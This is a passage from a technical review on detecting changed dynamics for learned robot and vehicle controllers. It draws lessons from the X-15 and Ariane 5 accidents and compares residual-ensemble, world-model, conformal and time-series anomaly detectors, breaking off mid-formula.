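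There was more time to act here than in most such accidents. The pilot noticed something 75 seconds before the end, only 14 seconds after the reassurance from the ground. Whether an automatic monitor would have detected the problem earlier depends on which quantity it measured. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), pilots had failed to notice component failures on this system, partly because the gains compensated for them. The aircraft kept flying almost normally while the controller used up its room for adjustment. A monitor that measured only the aircraft's motion could easily have missed such a failure too, so the gains would have been better to monitor. Likewise, when a learned policy adapts well to varied dynamics, the early part of a fault is harder to detect from outside.

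NASA (2015) noted in a review of the accident's lessons that the limit cycle was also one of several anomalies that looked benign within their own subsystems. Similarly, on a small scale, the braking vehicle can cope with a modest loss of grip or a slight slope, but not with both.

### A false reading on the first Ariane 5

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, makes a useful contrast, because the steering computer responded sensibly to data that were false. The rocket flew normally for about 36 seconds, then veered off course and broke up. Investigators recovered both guidance units from the swamp and savanna around the launch site, read out their memory and checked the software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) sets out the chain of events:

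1. Two identical guidance units measured the rocket's attitude and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. One function, which aligned the unit before launch, had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because Ariane 4 had needed that.
2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed considerably faster than Ariane 4. A number related to that speed grew too large for the 16-bit integer into which the software copied it (such an integer can hold at most 32,767), and the copying instruction caused an error.
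3. The specification required a unit to shut down after any error of this kind. The backup unit stopped first. The active unit stopped within the next 72-millisecond cycle for the same reason.
4. The active unit then transmitted a diagnostic pattern in place of flight data. The main computer processed the pattern as a real attitude and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight. Aerodynamic loads tore off the boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system.

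The rules of the rocket's motion didn't change during these events. The rocket's horizontal speed put the guidance software in an unfamiliar state that its designers had not allowed for, and the observation mechanism then failed. In the San Antonio flood, by contrast, the response to correct readings was wrong.

The units failed 36.7 seconds after the start of the main engine's ignition sequence, and the rocket began to disintegrate at about 39 seconds, leaving almost no time to act in flight. A monitor of residuals would have registered an enormous jump in attitude within one cycle, but the jump alone would not have shown whether the rocket had turned or the sensor had failed. An alarm would hardly have helped, since neither unit was still supplying a correct attitude.

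The engineers' best chance to prevent the failure came years earlier, when they identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed that physics or a wide safety margin would keep the values small, and because they wanted to keep the guidance computer below 80% of its capacity. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification. A ground test with simulated accelerations from that trajectory would have exposed the fault. The full-flight simulations missed it because they used software in place of the real guidance units.

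The Inquiry Board also criticised the assumption that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. A team relies on the same reasoning when it moves a trained policy to a heavier robot because the policy worked well on a lighter one.

The error arose in a calculation that was no longer needed, and the response to it did more damage than the error itself. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, where it makes sense to shut down a faulty unit and switch to an identical one, but a design error affects both units in the same way. *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, published by the European Space Agency, calls for a rule that no sensor may stop sending its best available data, and for complete closed-loop tests before every mission, with as much real equipment as possible.

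### What carries over to learned controllers

Some of these lessons apply to any kind of controller because they depend on physics. A flooded road weakens the brakes of a hand-programmed car as much as those of a car controlled by a neural network, and the time between the first sign of trouble and the loss of control depends mainly on speed, mass and height. The usable warning time was about 2 seconds for the rocket and 75 seconds for the X-15, while the robotaxi's has not been published. A detector could therefore be fast enough for the X-15 but too slow for the rocket.

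The Ariane failure is a weaker guide to how a learned controller fails. The Ariane software stopped and reported an error when a value passed a hard numerical limit at a particular line of code. A neural-network policy keeps issuing commands, so the accident starts later and leaves less evidence in the log. The limits of a learned policy are also harder to find in advance, because they have to be found mostly by testing, whereas an engineer could have compared the Ariane variable with the new trajectory on paper.

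Learned policies may also do better than hand-designed ones in some conditions, because a policy trained on many kinds of dynamics can acquire responses that nobody would have thought to program. The X-15 accident is a reason not to expect too much of this, since the aircraft's controller was designed to handle varied dynamics. Three accidents can't establish how often either kind of controller fails, or whether learned controllers are more or less dangerous.

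Most evidence about how changed dynamics affect learned policies still comes from simulation and laboratory trials, such as the robot-arm tests by Zhang and colleagues. The researchers know the exact cause of a failure because they introduced it, but they can't learn from these tests how often such changes occur in the field or what they damage.

### Why the public record is thin

Accidents are probably missing from the record largely because few controllers trained by reinforcement learning operate where they can hurt anyone. Laboratory robots work behind barriers or under the supervision of their developers, who treat a fall as a failed trial rather than an incident. Reporting rules also keep cases out of view.

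In the United States, the fullest public record covers road vehicles. Since June 2021, NHTSA has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving, under an order it revised in April 2025. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analysed 1,493 crashes in which the automated system was engaged during the last 30 seconds before impact. The order doesn't cover warehouse arms, legged robots or drones. Even for cars, it requires reports only for crashes. NHTSA can investigate other incidents, but a car that slides, recovers and drives on may leave no public record.

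Existing reports rarely contain the information needed to investigate a change in dynamics. As its title indicates, Wiacek's analysis sorts crashes by what the vehicle was doing beforehand and by the type of collision. These categories are useful for road safety but leave out grip, which crash narratives sometimes mention. In a January 2026 narrative from Austin, included in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, an SUV lost traction in a left turn and slid into the lane of a Waymo car turning beside it. The SUV's dynamics had changed, not the Waymo car's, and the exact date and street are withheld.

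Tesla used to remove the detailed descriptions from its crash reports as confidential business information, according to Samaa TV's *Tesla robotaxis involved in two remotely operated crashes in Texas*. The regulator's newer data include narratives of all 17 crashes linked to Tesla's robotaxi service. These narratives are only a few sentences long, and Tesla keeps the logs of states and commanded actions.

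Without such logs, a dynamics shift is easy to mistake for something else. An outsider who learns that a car slid on a wet road will blame the weather or the driving software, and both explanations may be partly right. Telling them apart requires a record of what the controller commanded, what the machine did and what it would have done under training conditions. The Ariane investigators had telemetry, two recovered memory units and the source code, and they published their findings six weeks after the launch. The X-15 investigators had to combine flight data with simulations of the control system. NASA published a new analysis in 2014, 47 years after the accident, because it still had questions about how the aircraft's systems had failed. A robot maker that logs only sensor readings and crash times might never learn that a dynamics shift caused an accident.

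## Scoring each step against a model of the training dynamics

A model fitted to training data can predict what the machine would have done under training conditions, which no log can show. The main family of monitors makes this prediction at every step while the agent runs. The monitor then computes an anomaly score from each residual, the gap between prediction and outcome. The score is higher when the data look less like the training data.

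### Building the monitor

Haider and colleagues give the procedure in its plainest form:

1. Run the finished policy in the environment where it trained, and record every state, action and next state. They recorded 50 episodes per task.
2. Fit a neural network to 90% of the recording, so that it predicts the next state from the current state and action.
3. Run the network on the remaining 10% and note how large its errors are when nothing has changed. These errors set the threshold.
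4. In deployment, predict the outcome of each action as the policy chooses it. When the next state arrives, compute the score and flag the step if the score exceeds the threshold.

The procedure's main advantage is that it needs no examples of changed dynamics, since nobody can list every way a road or a motor might change. It also needs nothing from the policy except its commands, so it works for any controller. It predicts only one step ahead, which learned models do well, whereas their errors grow quickly when they predict many steps in a row.

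When the vehicle brakes fully on the wet road, one step gives a residual of about 0.3 m/s, or two standard deviations of the usual scatter. The score stays low on both roads when the vehicle brakes gently.

### A model that predicts a range of outcomes

A network that outputs a single next speed gives no hint of how large an error is normal. An error of 0.3 m/s would be remarkable on smooth asphalt and ordinary on gravel. Haider and colleagues therefore use networks that output two numbers for each variable in the next state, a mean μ and a variance σ², which together describe a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. For each recorded next state s', training minimises

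½ log σ² + (s' − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term penalizes a predicted σ that is too large, and the second penalizes one that is too small. Suppose the mean is right and the real scatter is 0.15 m/s. A σ of 0.05 then gives an average loss of 1.50 and a σ of 0.45 gives −0.74, while the correct σ of 0.15 gives the lowest loss, −1.40. The network therefore learns how noisy each situation is without noise labels.

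They train five such networks. Each starts from different random weights and learns from its own bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement from the training transitions. A sample as large as the original set contains about 63% of the distinct transitions, so each network learns from somewhat different data.

At run time, the monitor draws 200 possible next states from each network's Gaussian, 1,000 in all. For each draw, it computes the squared difference from the observed next state, averaged over the state variables. Haider and colleagues compared the minimum, maximum, median and mean as ways to reduce these 1,000 errors to one score, and the minimum worked best in all their scenarios. With the minimum, a step counts as normal if any one draw is close to the observed next state.

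They acknowledge that the minimum has a weakness, because with enough draws one will land near any outcome. They did not run into this with states of 5 to 23 variables, but it would happen with the vehicle, whose speed is a single number. On either road, the nearest of 1,000 draws would usually lie within 0.01 m/s of the reading. For a state this small, the residual divided by the predicted standard deviation is a better score.

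They also tried scoring each step by the probability density that the predicted distribution gives to the observed state. This did about as well as sampling on a task with 5 state variables but clearly worse on one with 23, because tiny errors in many variables multiply into a very low density even on normal steps.

### Randomness in the environment and ignorance in the model

Even when the dynamics are unchanged, a prediction can be wrong for two reasons. The outcome may be random, as when a tyre hits a bump (aleatoric uncertainty), or the model may have seen too little data from similar situations to predict it (epistemic uncertainty). More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

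The predicted variance σ² accounts for randomness in the dynamics, while disagreement among the five networks measures uncertainty from limited training data. The networks learn nearly the same function where data are plentiful, so they agree on both the mean and the variance, but where data are scarce, their different starting weights and training samples lead to different predictions. At 12 m/s, all five might predict a next speed within 0.01 m/s of 11.4. At 20 m/s, a speed absent from training, they might predict 19.2, 19.3, 19.4, 19.5 and 19.6. The variance of those five means is 0.02. Adding it to the 0.0225 from ordinary scatter raises the total standard deviation from 0.15 to about 0.21 m/s, so a residual of 0.3 m/s is only about one and a half standard deviations.

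The networks' disagreement cannot directly reveal a dynamics shift, even though one can compute it before the next state arrives. The networks receive only the state and the action, which are the same on the wet road as on the dry one, so all five predict the same wrong speed, 11.4 m/s. Disagreement rises only later, if the change carries the agent into unfamiliar states.

Haider and colleagues tested a similar score, the variance over all 1,000 draws. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random changed step scores higher than a random unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance. The variance had an AUROC of 0.49 and 0.48 on two tasks and 0.70 and 0.74 on two others, while the prediction-error score had 0.85 to 0.96 on the same tasks. They conjecture that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes in anomalous states. That may be part of the reason, but the variance also ignores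 the outcome, so it would do badly even with perfect networks.

Disagreement among the networks is still worth logging next to the residual. A large residual is good evidence that the dynamics have changed if the networks agree, and much weaker evidence if they disagree. The test can fail, though, because five networks that all trained on gentle braking may make the same wrong prediction for full braking.

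### What the ensemble detects

Haider and colleagues tested the ensemble on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), running with a two-legged robot (HalfCheetah), pushing an object with a robot arm (Pusher), and reaching a target with one (Reacher). In each task, they made one change at a random step and kept it until the episode ended. They scaled all body masses, scaled the commanded action, added a constant to it, added noise to it, or pushed on one part of the robot with a constant force. The changes to the action also count as dynamics shifts, because the log records the original command.

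Each disturbance was tested at two strengths. Minor ones changed the original values by 1%, and severe ones by up to 100%, at settings chosen to affect the policy visibly without wrecking it. The table gives the AUROC averaged over disturbances. The last column shows the best of the simpler methods, which measures the distance from each step (state, action and next state) to the nearest steps in the training data.

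| Task | Ensemble, minor | Ensemble, severe | Nearest neighbours, severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Pusher | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Reacher | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

For minor disturbances, a result near 0.5 is desirable, because the policies lost at most 1% of their reward and an alarm would have been a nuisance. Several simpler methods scored far below chance, down to 0.23 on Pusher. Each episode opens with a short phase in which the robot moves from its starting position to a stable one. States from this phase are rare in the data, so methods that look for rare states gave them higher anomaly scores than the disturbed steps later on.

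The detector performs well on severe disturbances, but the CartPole results show that its score measures how far the dynamics have changed, whether or not the policy can cope. The CartPole policy lost only 2% of its reward under severe disturbances, yet the detector reached its best AUROC there, 0.96. The policy corrected for each disturbance and kept the pole up, but the effects of its corrections differed from the model's predictions. Haider and colleagues proposed that alarms should be for changes that hurt the policy, and by that criterion many of these detections would be false alarms. An engineer who has worked out the tolerated range of each quantity has to set the threshold so that scores for changes inside the range stay below it, because the basic method does not do this automatically.

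Testing only two strengths also leaves out intermediate disturbances, which matter most for the braking vehicle because its limit is a 20% loss of grip. Haider and colleagues did test a range of strengths, but only for one disturbance on one task, the force on the Reacher arm. Encouragingly, detection improved steadily as the force grew and was already very good when the reward had dropped only slightly.

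A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a timely alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues reran the ensemble with a rule that accumulates the score over time, tuned to raise a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes. On CartPole it detected every type of severe change within three steps on average. On Reacher the AUROC was at least 0.95 for four of the five types, but the alarm took an average of 53 steps for action noise and over 190 for the other three. Missed changes were counted as full-length episodes of about 200 steps, so for those three types the alarm rarely came at all. The scores separated changed from unchanged steps well enough, but the rule failed to turn them into timely alarms.

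### Predicting several steps ahead

Haider and colleagues limit their method to tasks where the agent observes the full state. When the agent observes only part of it, the model needs some memory of earlier readings. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) had already introduced a detector with such memory, using recurrent networks, which carry an internal summary of everything they have received so far. The networks learn to generate samples from the distribution of the next reading, without assuming it is Gaussian. To predict further ahead, the detector feeds each sampled prediction back in as if it were a real reading. The score is the average absolute difference between the sampled predictions and the reading that eventually arrives. Five networks with eight samples each were enough.

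The experiments covered horizons of 1, 10 and 20 steps on seven simulated tasks, with four kinds of sensor fault and four kinds of dynamics change (wind from either side, altered gravity, and altered body parts or motor power). Longer horizons clearly helped with slow sensor drift, which is tiny at any one step. They made little difference for dynamics changes, where one step was slightly better.

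A calculation for the vehicle suggests why. After ten steps of full braking on the wet road, the speed is 3 m/s above the prediction. Random errors, if independent, add up to only about 0.47 m/s, so the evidence grows from two standard deviations after one step to more than six after ten. But the monitor has to wait a full second for its first comparison, and after about half a second even dry-road braking could not save the vehicle. A running total of one-step residuals accumulates evidence in the same way but can be checked at every step, and it reaches about four and a half standard deviations after five steps.

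Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) report in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* that predicting two steps ahead gave more accurate detection than predicting one, but raised alarms later. They suggest two-step prediction for systems in which a single step changes the state too little to notice.

Memory affected detection more than horizon did. When Danesh and Fern replaced the recurrent memory with a fixed window of past readings, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.78 on one task and from 0.87 to 0.80 on another. An ensemble of five networks also beat a single network on every task, by 3 to 8 points.

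Danesh and Fern found that dynamics changes were harder to detect than sensor faults. Their main detector's AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.87 for dynamics changes, while for sensor faults it was at least 0.98 on six of the seven tasks. The dynamics changes also generally reduced the policies' reward more. The detectors raised false alarms on roughly 10% of normal steps, or about one per second at ten steps per second. Danesh and Fern call this rate orders of magnitude too high for practical use.

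Their detector may have performed worse because it predicts each reading from earlier readings and doesn't receive the action. A model like that can't distinguish a vehicle that brakes gently on a dry road from one that brakes fully on a wet road, unless the earlier readings reveal which command the policy gave. When Haider and colleagues ran this detector on their severe disturbances, it scored between 0.42 and 0.67. Adding actions to two of their other baselines raised the CartPole scores from 0.49 to 0.65 and from 0.55 to 0.64. A dynamics monitor should take the commanded action as an input.

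*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) uses the agent's own world model, a learned simulator of its surroundings, to predict several steps ahead. It averages the prediction errors for states and rewards over those steps and flags a change when either average moves more than three standard deviations from its recent mean. It explicitly assumes that the policy is also not confident in situations the model predicts badly, because both learned from the same data. The CartPole result above is a counterexample to any strong form of this assumption, since the policy did fine there despite high prediction error.

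### World models and camera images

Comparing predicted and actual camera images pixel by pixel is a poor idea because a moving shadow changes thousands of pixels, while a slightly slower wheel changes only a few. Many agents that learn from images therefore use a world model that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts in that form. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) uses one such model, DreamerV2, as a detector.

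DreamerV2 keeps a running summary of the past. At each step it computes two probability distributions over the latent state, one from the summary alone, before the new image arrives, and one from the summary and the image together. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from the other and is zero when they are identical. If the world behaves as it did in training, the image adds little that the summary did not already predict, so the divergence is small.

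Instead of choosing a threshold for that divergence, as is usual, Zollicoffer and colleagues derive one from the model at every step. They run the model twice more with its memory blanked, once with the current image and once without, and measure how far each result diverges from the full estimate. The threshold is the divergence without the image minus the divergence with it. In a well-trained model under normal conditions, the threshold is large, because the image alone gives a fair estimate and having neither image nor memory gives a poor one. When something new appears, the divergence being tested rises and the threshold tends to fall. If the threshold drops below zero, the step automatically counts as novel, because a divergence can't be negative.

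The method needs no tuning, and its false alarm rate was 1% or less in every normal environment tested. The comparison detector, Danesh and Fern's, had rates of 17% to 43% on Atari games and as high as 68% on one control task. But the inequality is a pattern observed during training, with no proof that it holds in a new environment. The method also gives engineers no way to accept more false alarms in exchange for a faster warning.

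The detector caught visual changes, such as cars turning invisible in a driving game, almost immediately. Physical changes generally took longer. For a simulated walking robot, it detected higher friction after 6 steps on average and lower friction after 17. For a humanoid, it took 19 and 60 steps. For a four-legged robot with altered damping, it took 90 to 113 steps, and its AUROC was 0.51, about the same as chance. Danesh and Fern found the same pattern with a very different kind of model. Their detector was often faster on these control tasks, but delays mean little without false alarm rates, because a detector that fires constantly will always fire soon after a change.

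World models have also become a common basis for monitors on robot arms. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes several, including Check-VLA, which compares a robot's committed actions against a separately trained model whose parameters stay fixed during the check. Fixing the parameters is important because a model that kept learning in deployment would gradually adapt to the changed dynamics, so the check would miss them.

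*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) trained a model only on successful runs of a real two-armed robot and used the model's uncertainty as the score. The score was a reliable sign of failure and ran fast enough for live use. This seems to conflict with the weak results Haider and colleagues got from a variance score, probably because the two studies tested different things. A robot that fumbles an object ends up in situations missing from its training data, where uncertainty is high, whereas the first second of braking on a wet road looks ordinary. *FARM* (2026) trains a small detector on the internal states of a frozen world model, using labelled failures. The labels sharpen the signal, but relying on them gives up the main advantage of the residual approach, which needs no examples of what can go wrong.

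### What a conformal guarantee covers

All these scores need a threshold, ideally with a guarantee on its error rate. Conformal prediction provides one kind of guarantee, but it is easy to misread.

Suppose an engineer records 19 normal emergency stops, notes the largest residual in each, and sets the alarm threshold at the largest of the 19. If the next stop is also normal, its largest residual is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the chance that it ranks first and causes a false alarm is 1 in 20. This holds regardless of how the errors are distributed or how good the model is. To lower the rate to 1 in 1,000, the engineer needs 999 recorded stops.

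The only assumption is exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the 20 stops would make no statistical difference. Separate stops on the same road with the same frozen policy come close to this, but individual steps within a stop do not, because each follows from the one before. The study of the two-armed robot acknowledges that its calibration violates exchangeability, though the thresholds worked in practice. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calibrates on whole successful runs, which gives a proper bound on the probability of flagging a new successful run at any step. It also notes that a guarantee of detecting failures would need failure data, which the method deliberately does without. The bound is also an average over runs, so the false alarm rate could be 5% overall but much higher on the rare steepest hill.

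Prashant and colleagues claim a guarantee on detection instead. Their detector uses five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that, given the current state, compress the next state into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The networks reconstruct common transitions well and rare ones badly, so the reconstruction error is the score. They collect these errors over many normal steps and set the threshold at the δ quantile, so that a fraction δ of the errors fall below it. A step raises the alarm if all five networks' errors are at or above the threshold. They state that this guarantees a detection rate of 1−δ.

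If δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 5th percentile of normal errors, so a single network would raise the alarm on the 95% of normal steps whose errors exceed it. Requiring all five networks to agree lowers this to about 77% if their errors are independent. The reduction is smaller if the errors are correlated, as they usually are for networks trained on the same data. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false positive rate, and they use the ensemble to reduce it.

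The guarantee also assumes that a change in the environment makes the errors larger, or at least no smaller, which the calibration data cannot establish. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it could fail for a jammed joint, because the next state of a robot that hardly moves is easy to reconstruct. Even when it holds, the guarantee for a single network is only that the alarm goes off on at least 95% of changed steps, and it already goes off on 95% of normal ones. An alarm that went off at random on 95% of steps would meet the same guarantee. For the five-network rule, the guaranteed rate drops to 75%, because any one of the five errors can fall short.

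Their detector still performed respectably. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, was 0.70 to 0.86 for changed physical parameters such as gravity and mass across four simulated tasks, and 0.76 to 0.81 for random disturbances of the action. In their runs it mostly did better than the ensemble of Haider and colleagues, although such rankings shift from one test to the next. The guarantee adds little to these figures. For a deployed monitor, the useful conformal guarantee is the one on false alarms, and how often the monitor detects real changes has to be measured in tests.

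### Changes that hardly raise the score

Random scatter limits how much a single step can reveal. For the braking vehicle, the table shows the AUROC for distinguishing full-braking steps on a road with reduced grip from the same steps on a dry road, assuming a perfect model and normally distributed errors. One column uses only the size of the residual, as squared-error scores do. The other keeps its sign, so only braking weaker than predicted counts as evidence of a change.

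| Loss of grip | Shift per step (m/s) | AUROC, size only | AUROC, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

At a 25% loss the vehicle already hits the obstacle, and detection from a single step without the sign of the error is not far above chance. Keeping the sign has no drawback when the engineer knows which direction is dangerous, and it also stops new tyres from setting off the alarm. Most published detectors use the squared error, which discards the sign. The model here is already perfect, so only more steps or a less noisy sensor can improve these figures.

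Chobanov (2023) points out in a master's thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that a Gaussian model fits badly when one action can have several distinct outcomes. Suppose the vehicle trained on a road with scattered wet patches, where full braking took off 0.6 m/s on half the steps and 0.3 m/s on the other half. A Gaussian model would predict a loss of 0.45 m/s, which almost never happens. On a fully wet road, full braking would take off 0.3 m/s at every step, which is within one standard deviation of that prediction. Even with a model that represented both outcomes correctly, no single step would look unusual, because only the frequency of each outcome has changed.

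Averaging the error over many sampled predictions, as Danesh and Fern do, creates the opposite problem. Half the samples miss whichever outcome occurs, so a normal step can look anomalous. Taking the minimum error avoids this. Chobanov instead hides parts of a short window of readings, leaving one or more later readings visible, and has a network fill in the hidden parts. The visible readings show which of the possible outcomes occurred. He reports that this detected changes in noisy and random versions of a few small tasks.

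One-step scores can miss disturbances that are correlated over time. When Nasvytis and colleagues made the noise on the state correlated without making it larger, the ensemble of Haider and colleagues averaged an AUROC of 0.57, since its score contains only the size of the error at each step. When the noise acted on the observations, the ensemble averaged 0.59. On Reacher, however, it reached 0.81 to 0.87 if each noise value depended on the previous one, and stayed at 0.50 if each depended on the value two steps back. A model that compares neighbouring readings can detect a correlation between neighbours but not a longer one. These disturbances show up in the sequence of residuals, where errors that used to change sign at random now keep the same sign for many steps.

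### High scores when nothing has changed

A fitted model is weak where training data are thin, which is a particular problem for the vehicle. If an engineer records only everyday trips, which include few emergency stops, the model will be worst at predicting them, even though they are the one action that reveals a wet road.

Zollicoffer and colleagues show how this produces false alarms. In a small grid world, an agent learned to go through a door from left to right and never had a reason to look back at it. When it later saw the back of the door, the detector flagged the view as novel, although neither the door nor the rules of movement had changed. In a test where the real change was a goal that no longer worked, the standard detector's accuracy was 0.49. It rose to 0.91 after they retrained the agent from both sides of the door, so that the model had seen both views. The score and the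 detection rule were the same in both cases. For a real vehicle, the equivalent is to record deliberate hard stops at many speeds on a closed track before fitting the model.

Whether an alarm in an unfamiliar state is a mistake depends on the monitor's purpose. Prashant and colleagues include such states among those a detector should find, and their detector found them with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.94. An alarm at 20 m/s, a speed not covered in training, is appropriate if the response is to slow down, since the vehicle needs caution at that speed on any road, but it is a false alarm if the response is to replace the brakes.

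Prediction error also drifts during a normal run. Mittag and colleagues found that it depends on the phase of the episode and typically rises towards the end, especially near contacts, such as when a foot lands or a gripper closes. Contacts are abrupt, and a smooth network approximates them poorly. A single threshold for the whole run will therefore be too high for the quiet phases and too low for the contacts. Because the anomalous steps in a test always come after the normal ones, the drift can also make a detector score well even if it has not detected the anomaly. If a task has repeating phases, engineers can partly correct for the drift by fitting a separate normal range to each phase. Driving in traffic has few such phases, so the detector has to rely on the model's predicted variance instead.

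## Detecting a change without a transition model

Many of a residual monitor's false alarms come from its dynamics model, which is least accurate where training data are sparse. Some detectors use no dynamics model. They learn what the states, the policy's outputs or the rewards usually look like in training, and give a high score when new data look different. An engineer can add one to a finished system without fitting any dynamics, and several work even if nobody logs the commands. Many also score a stretch of time instead of a single step, so they can detect disturbances that leave every step looking normal. But most of them do not compare an action with its own consequence.

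### Patterns in a window of states

DEXTER, the detector that Nasvytis and colleagues propose, keeps the last ten states and treats each state variable as a separate time series. For each series, the software library tsfresh computes statistics such as the minimum, the number of peaks, the correlation between readings a few steps apart and the strength of different frequencies. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports 794 such statistics per variable.

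An isolation forest, a collection of random trees built from windows of normal data, turns these statistics into a score. Each tree repeatedly splits the windows on a random statistic, at a random value between the smallest and largest in its sample, until the windows are separated. Unusual windows usually take fewer splits to isolate than typical ones, so a low average number of splits across the trees gives a high score. DEXTER trains one forest per state variable, averages their scores, and needs no examples of anomalies.

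A window of consecutive readings reveals correlated noise because it shows how each reading relates to the one before. If the vehicle's speed readings have the usual 0.15 m/s of scatter and the errors are independent, consecutive errors differ by about 0.21 m/s. If each error retains 95% of the previous one, they differ by only about 0.05 m/s, even though the errors are just as large.

Nasvytis and colleagues built three test environments around this kind of change. The noise in these environments follows an autoregressive process, in which each value is a multiple φ of an earlier value plus a new random term. One-step correlation uses the previous value, Y_t = φY_{t−1} + ε_t. Two-step correlation uses the value before that, Y_t = φY_{t−2} + ε_t, so neighbouring values are independent.

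- In ARTS, the true state never changes and the agent observes only the noise.
- In ARNO, the noise is added to the state after each transition, on its way to the agent. This is an observation shift.
- In ARNS, the noise is added to the state before each transition, so it alters what happens next. This is a dynamics shift.

In the second and third environments, the agent trains with independent noise strong enough to reduce its reward by about 1%, 25% or 50%. At a random step in the test, the noise becomes correlated but stays the same size. With φ = 0.95, the formula makes the noise about 3.2 times larger in the long run unless the random part shrinks to compensate, so anyone rebuilding these tests should check the size.

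On ARTS, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.89 for one-step correlation and 0.83 for two-step correlation. The ensemble of dynamics models scored 0.51 and 0.50, but the test may be unfair to it, because its minimum-error score works poorly for a single variable. With observation noise, DEXTER averaged 0.88 on CartPole, 0.88 on Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed arm) and 0.73 on Reacher.

The results for changed dynamics were weaker. With noise on the state, DEXTER averaged 0.79 on CartPole and 0.60 on Reacher, where it scored 0.51 to 0.56 for one-step correlation, barely better than chance. With an alarm rule that accumulates the score over time, it took 17 to 38 steps on average to detect the change on CartPole, which would be two to four seconds for the braking vehicle. Even the ten-step window is long for an emergency stop, because half a second into the stop, when it is already almost too late, half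 of the window still comes from before the braking began.

### Two statistics instead of 794

With the usual settings, a path through one of the forest's trees has at most eight splits, so it tests any one of the 794 statistics only about 1% of the time. A change that affects just a few statistics will hardly alter the forest's score.

DEEDEE keeps the isolation forests but gives them two statistics per variable. Its abstract describes these as an episode's mean and a similarity to a summary of the training data. The method section describes something simpler, in which both come from the last ten steps. One is the mean of the ten readings. The other measures how similar the latest reading is to the other nine:

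k = s · exp(−d/σ²)

Here d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest reading and each of the others, and s and σ are constants that set the scale. The training data affect the calculation only through the forests.

Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why these two numbers detect correlated noise even though neither measures correlation. A calculation suggests that correlation affects both. For independent noise around a steady value, d averages 18 times the noise variance, but only about 4 times the variance if each noise value retains 95% of the previous one. The mean also scatters about three times as widely, because errors that persist don't cancel. With two-step correlation, d falls only to about 11 times the variance. This is consistent with DEEDEE's lower scores for two-step than for one-step correlation in all six observation-noise settings.

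The paper's headline claims are about 600 times less computation and about 5 percentage points more accuracy. Both hold only under particular conditions.

The saving in computation was measured as training time. On 45 episodes of the Pusher task, DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds and DEXTER in 20 minutes. Aljaafari and colleagues don't report the number of operations or the time taken to score a step, and scoring time is what matters on a deployed machine. Computing two statistics must take far less work than computing 794, but nobody has measured how much less. The ensemble of dynamics models trained in 4 minutes, a fifth of DEXTER's time, so avoiding a transition model doesn't necessarily save training time. DEEDEE also needs another 100 episodes to tune σ. Aljaafari and colleagues don't state whether these contained anomalies. If they did, the tuning used information that a real deployment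 would lack.

On observation noise, DEEDEE's average AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.81 for DEXTER. On state noise, which changes the dynamics, DEEDEE's lead was larger, 0.79 to 0.70. Most of DEEDEE's improvement over DEXTER came from Reacher, and on CartPole the two detectors were within 2 points of each other. On changes to body mass, motor commands and external forces, DEEDEE averaged 0.76, slightly below DEXTER's 0.79.

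The results on these physical changes are hard to trust for either detector. Nasvytis and colleagues found that DEXTER scored 0.71 to 0.76 on all ten minor disturbances, but lower on the severe version of nine of them. DEEDEE's AUROC was identical for the minor and severe versions in seven of ten cases. A detector that responded to the disturbance should score higher when the disturbance is larger. The detectors' outputs may instead drift over an episode, as prediction errors do. Running the detectors on undisturbed episodes with a made-up onset time would test this.

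Nasvytis and colleagues also add to the doubt by reporting the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. A score that falls after the change therefore counts as a success, and no result can be below 0.5. But DEXTER's alarm rule responds only to scores that rise. An engineer who wants to use either detector should first check whether its score rises or falls after a change.

### When only the response to the action has changed

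Neither detector reads the action, so both have the same weakness as Danesh and Fern's. Suppose that in training the vehicle often braked at half strength on a dry road, for obstacles still far away, and slowed by 3 m/s². Its speed at successive steps was 12.0, 11.7, 11.4 m/s and so on. Full braking on a wet road produces the same series, so every speed and every statistic of the series is normal.

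The states could still reveal the change in principle. A frozen policy π and the environment together produce the next state with probability

P_π(s'|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · P(s'|s,a)

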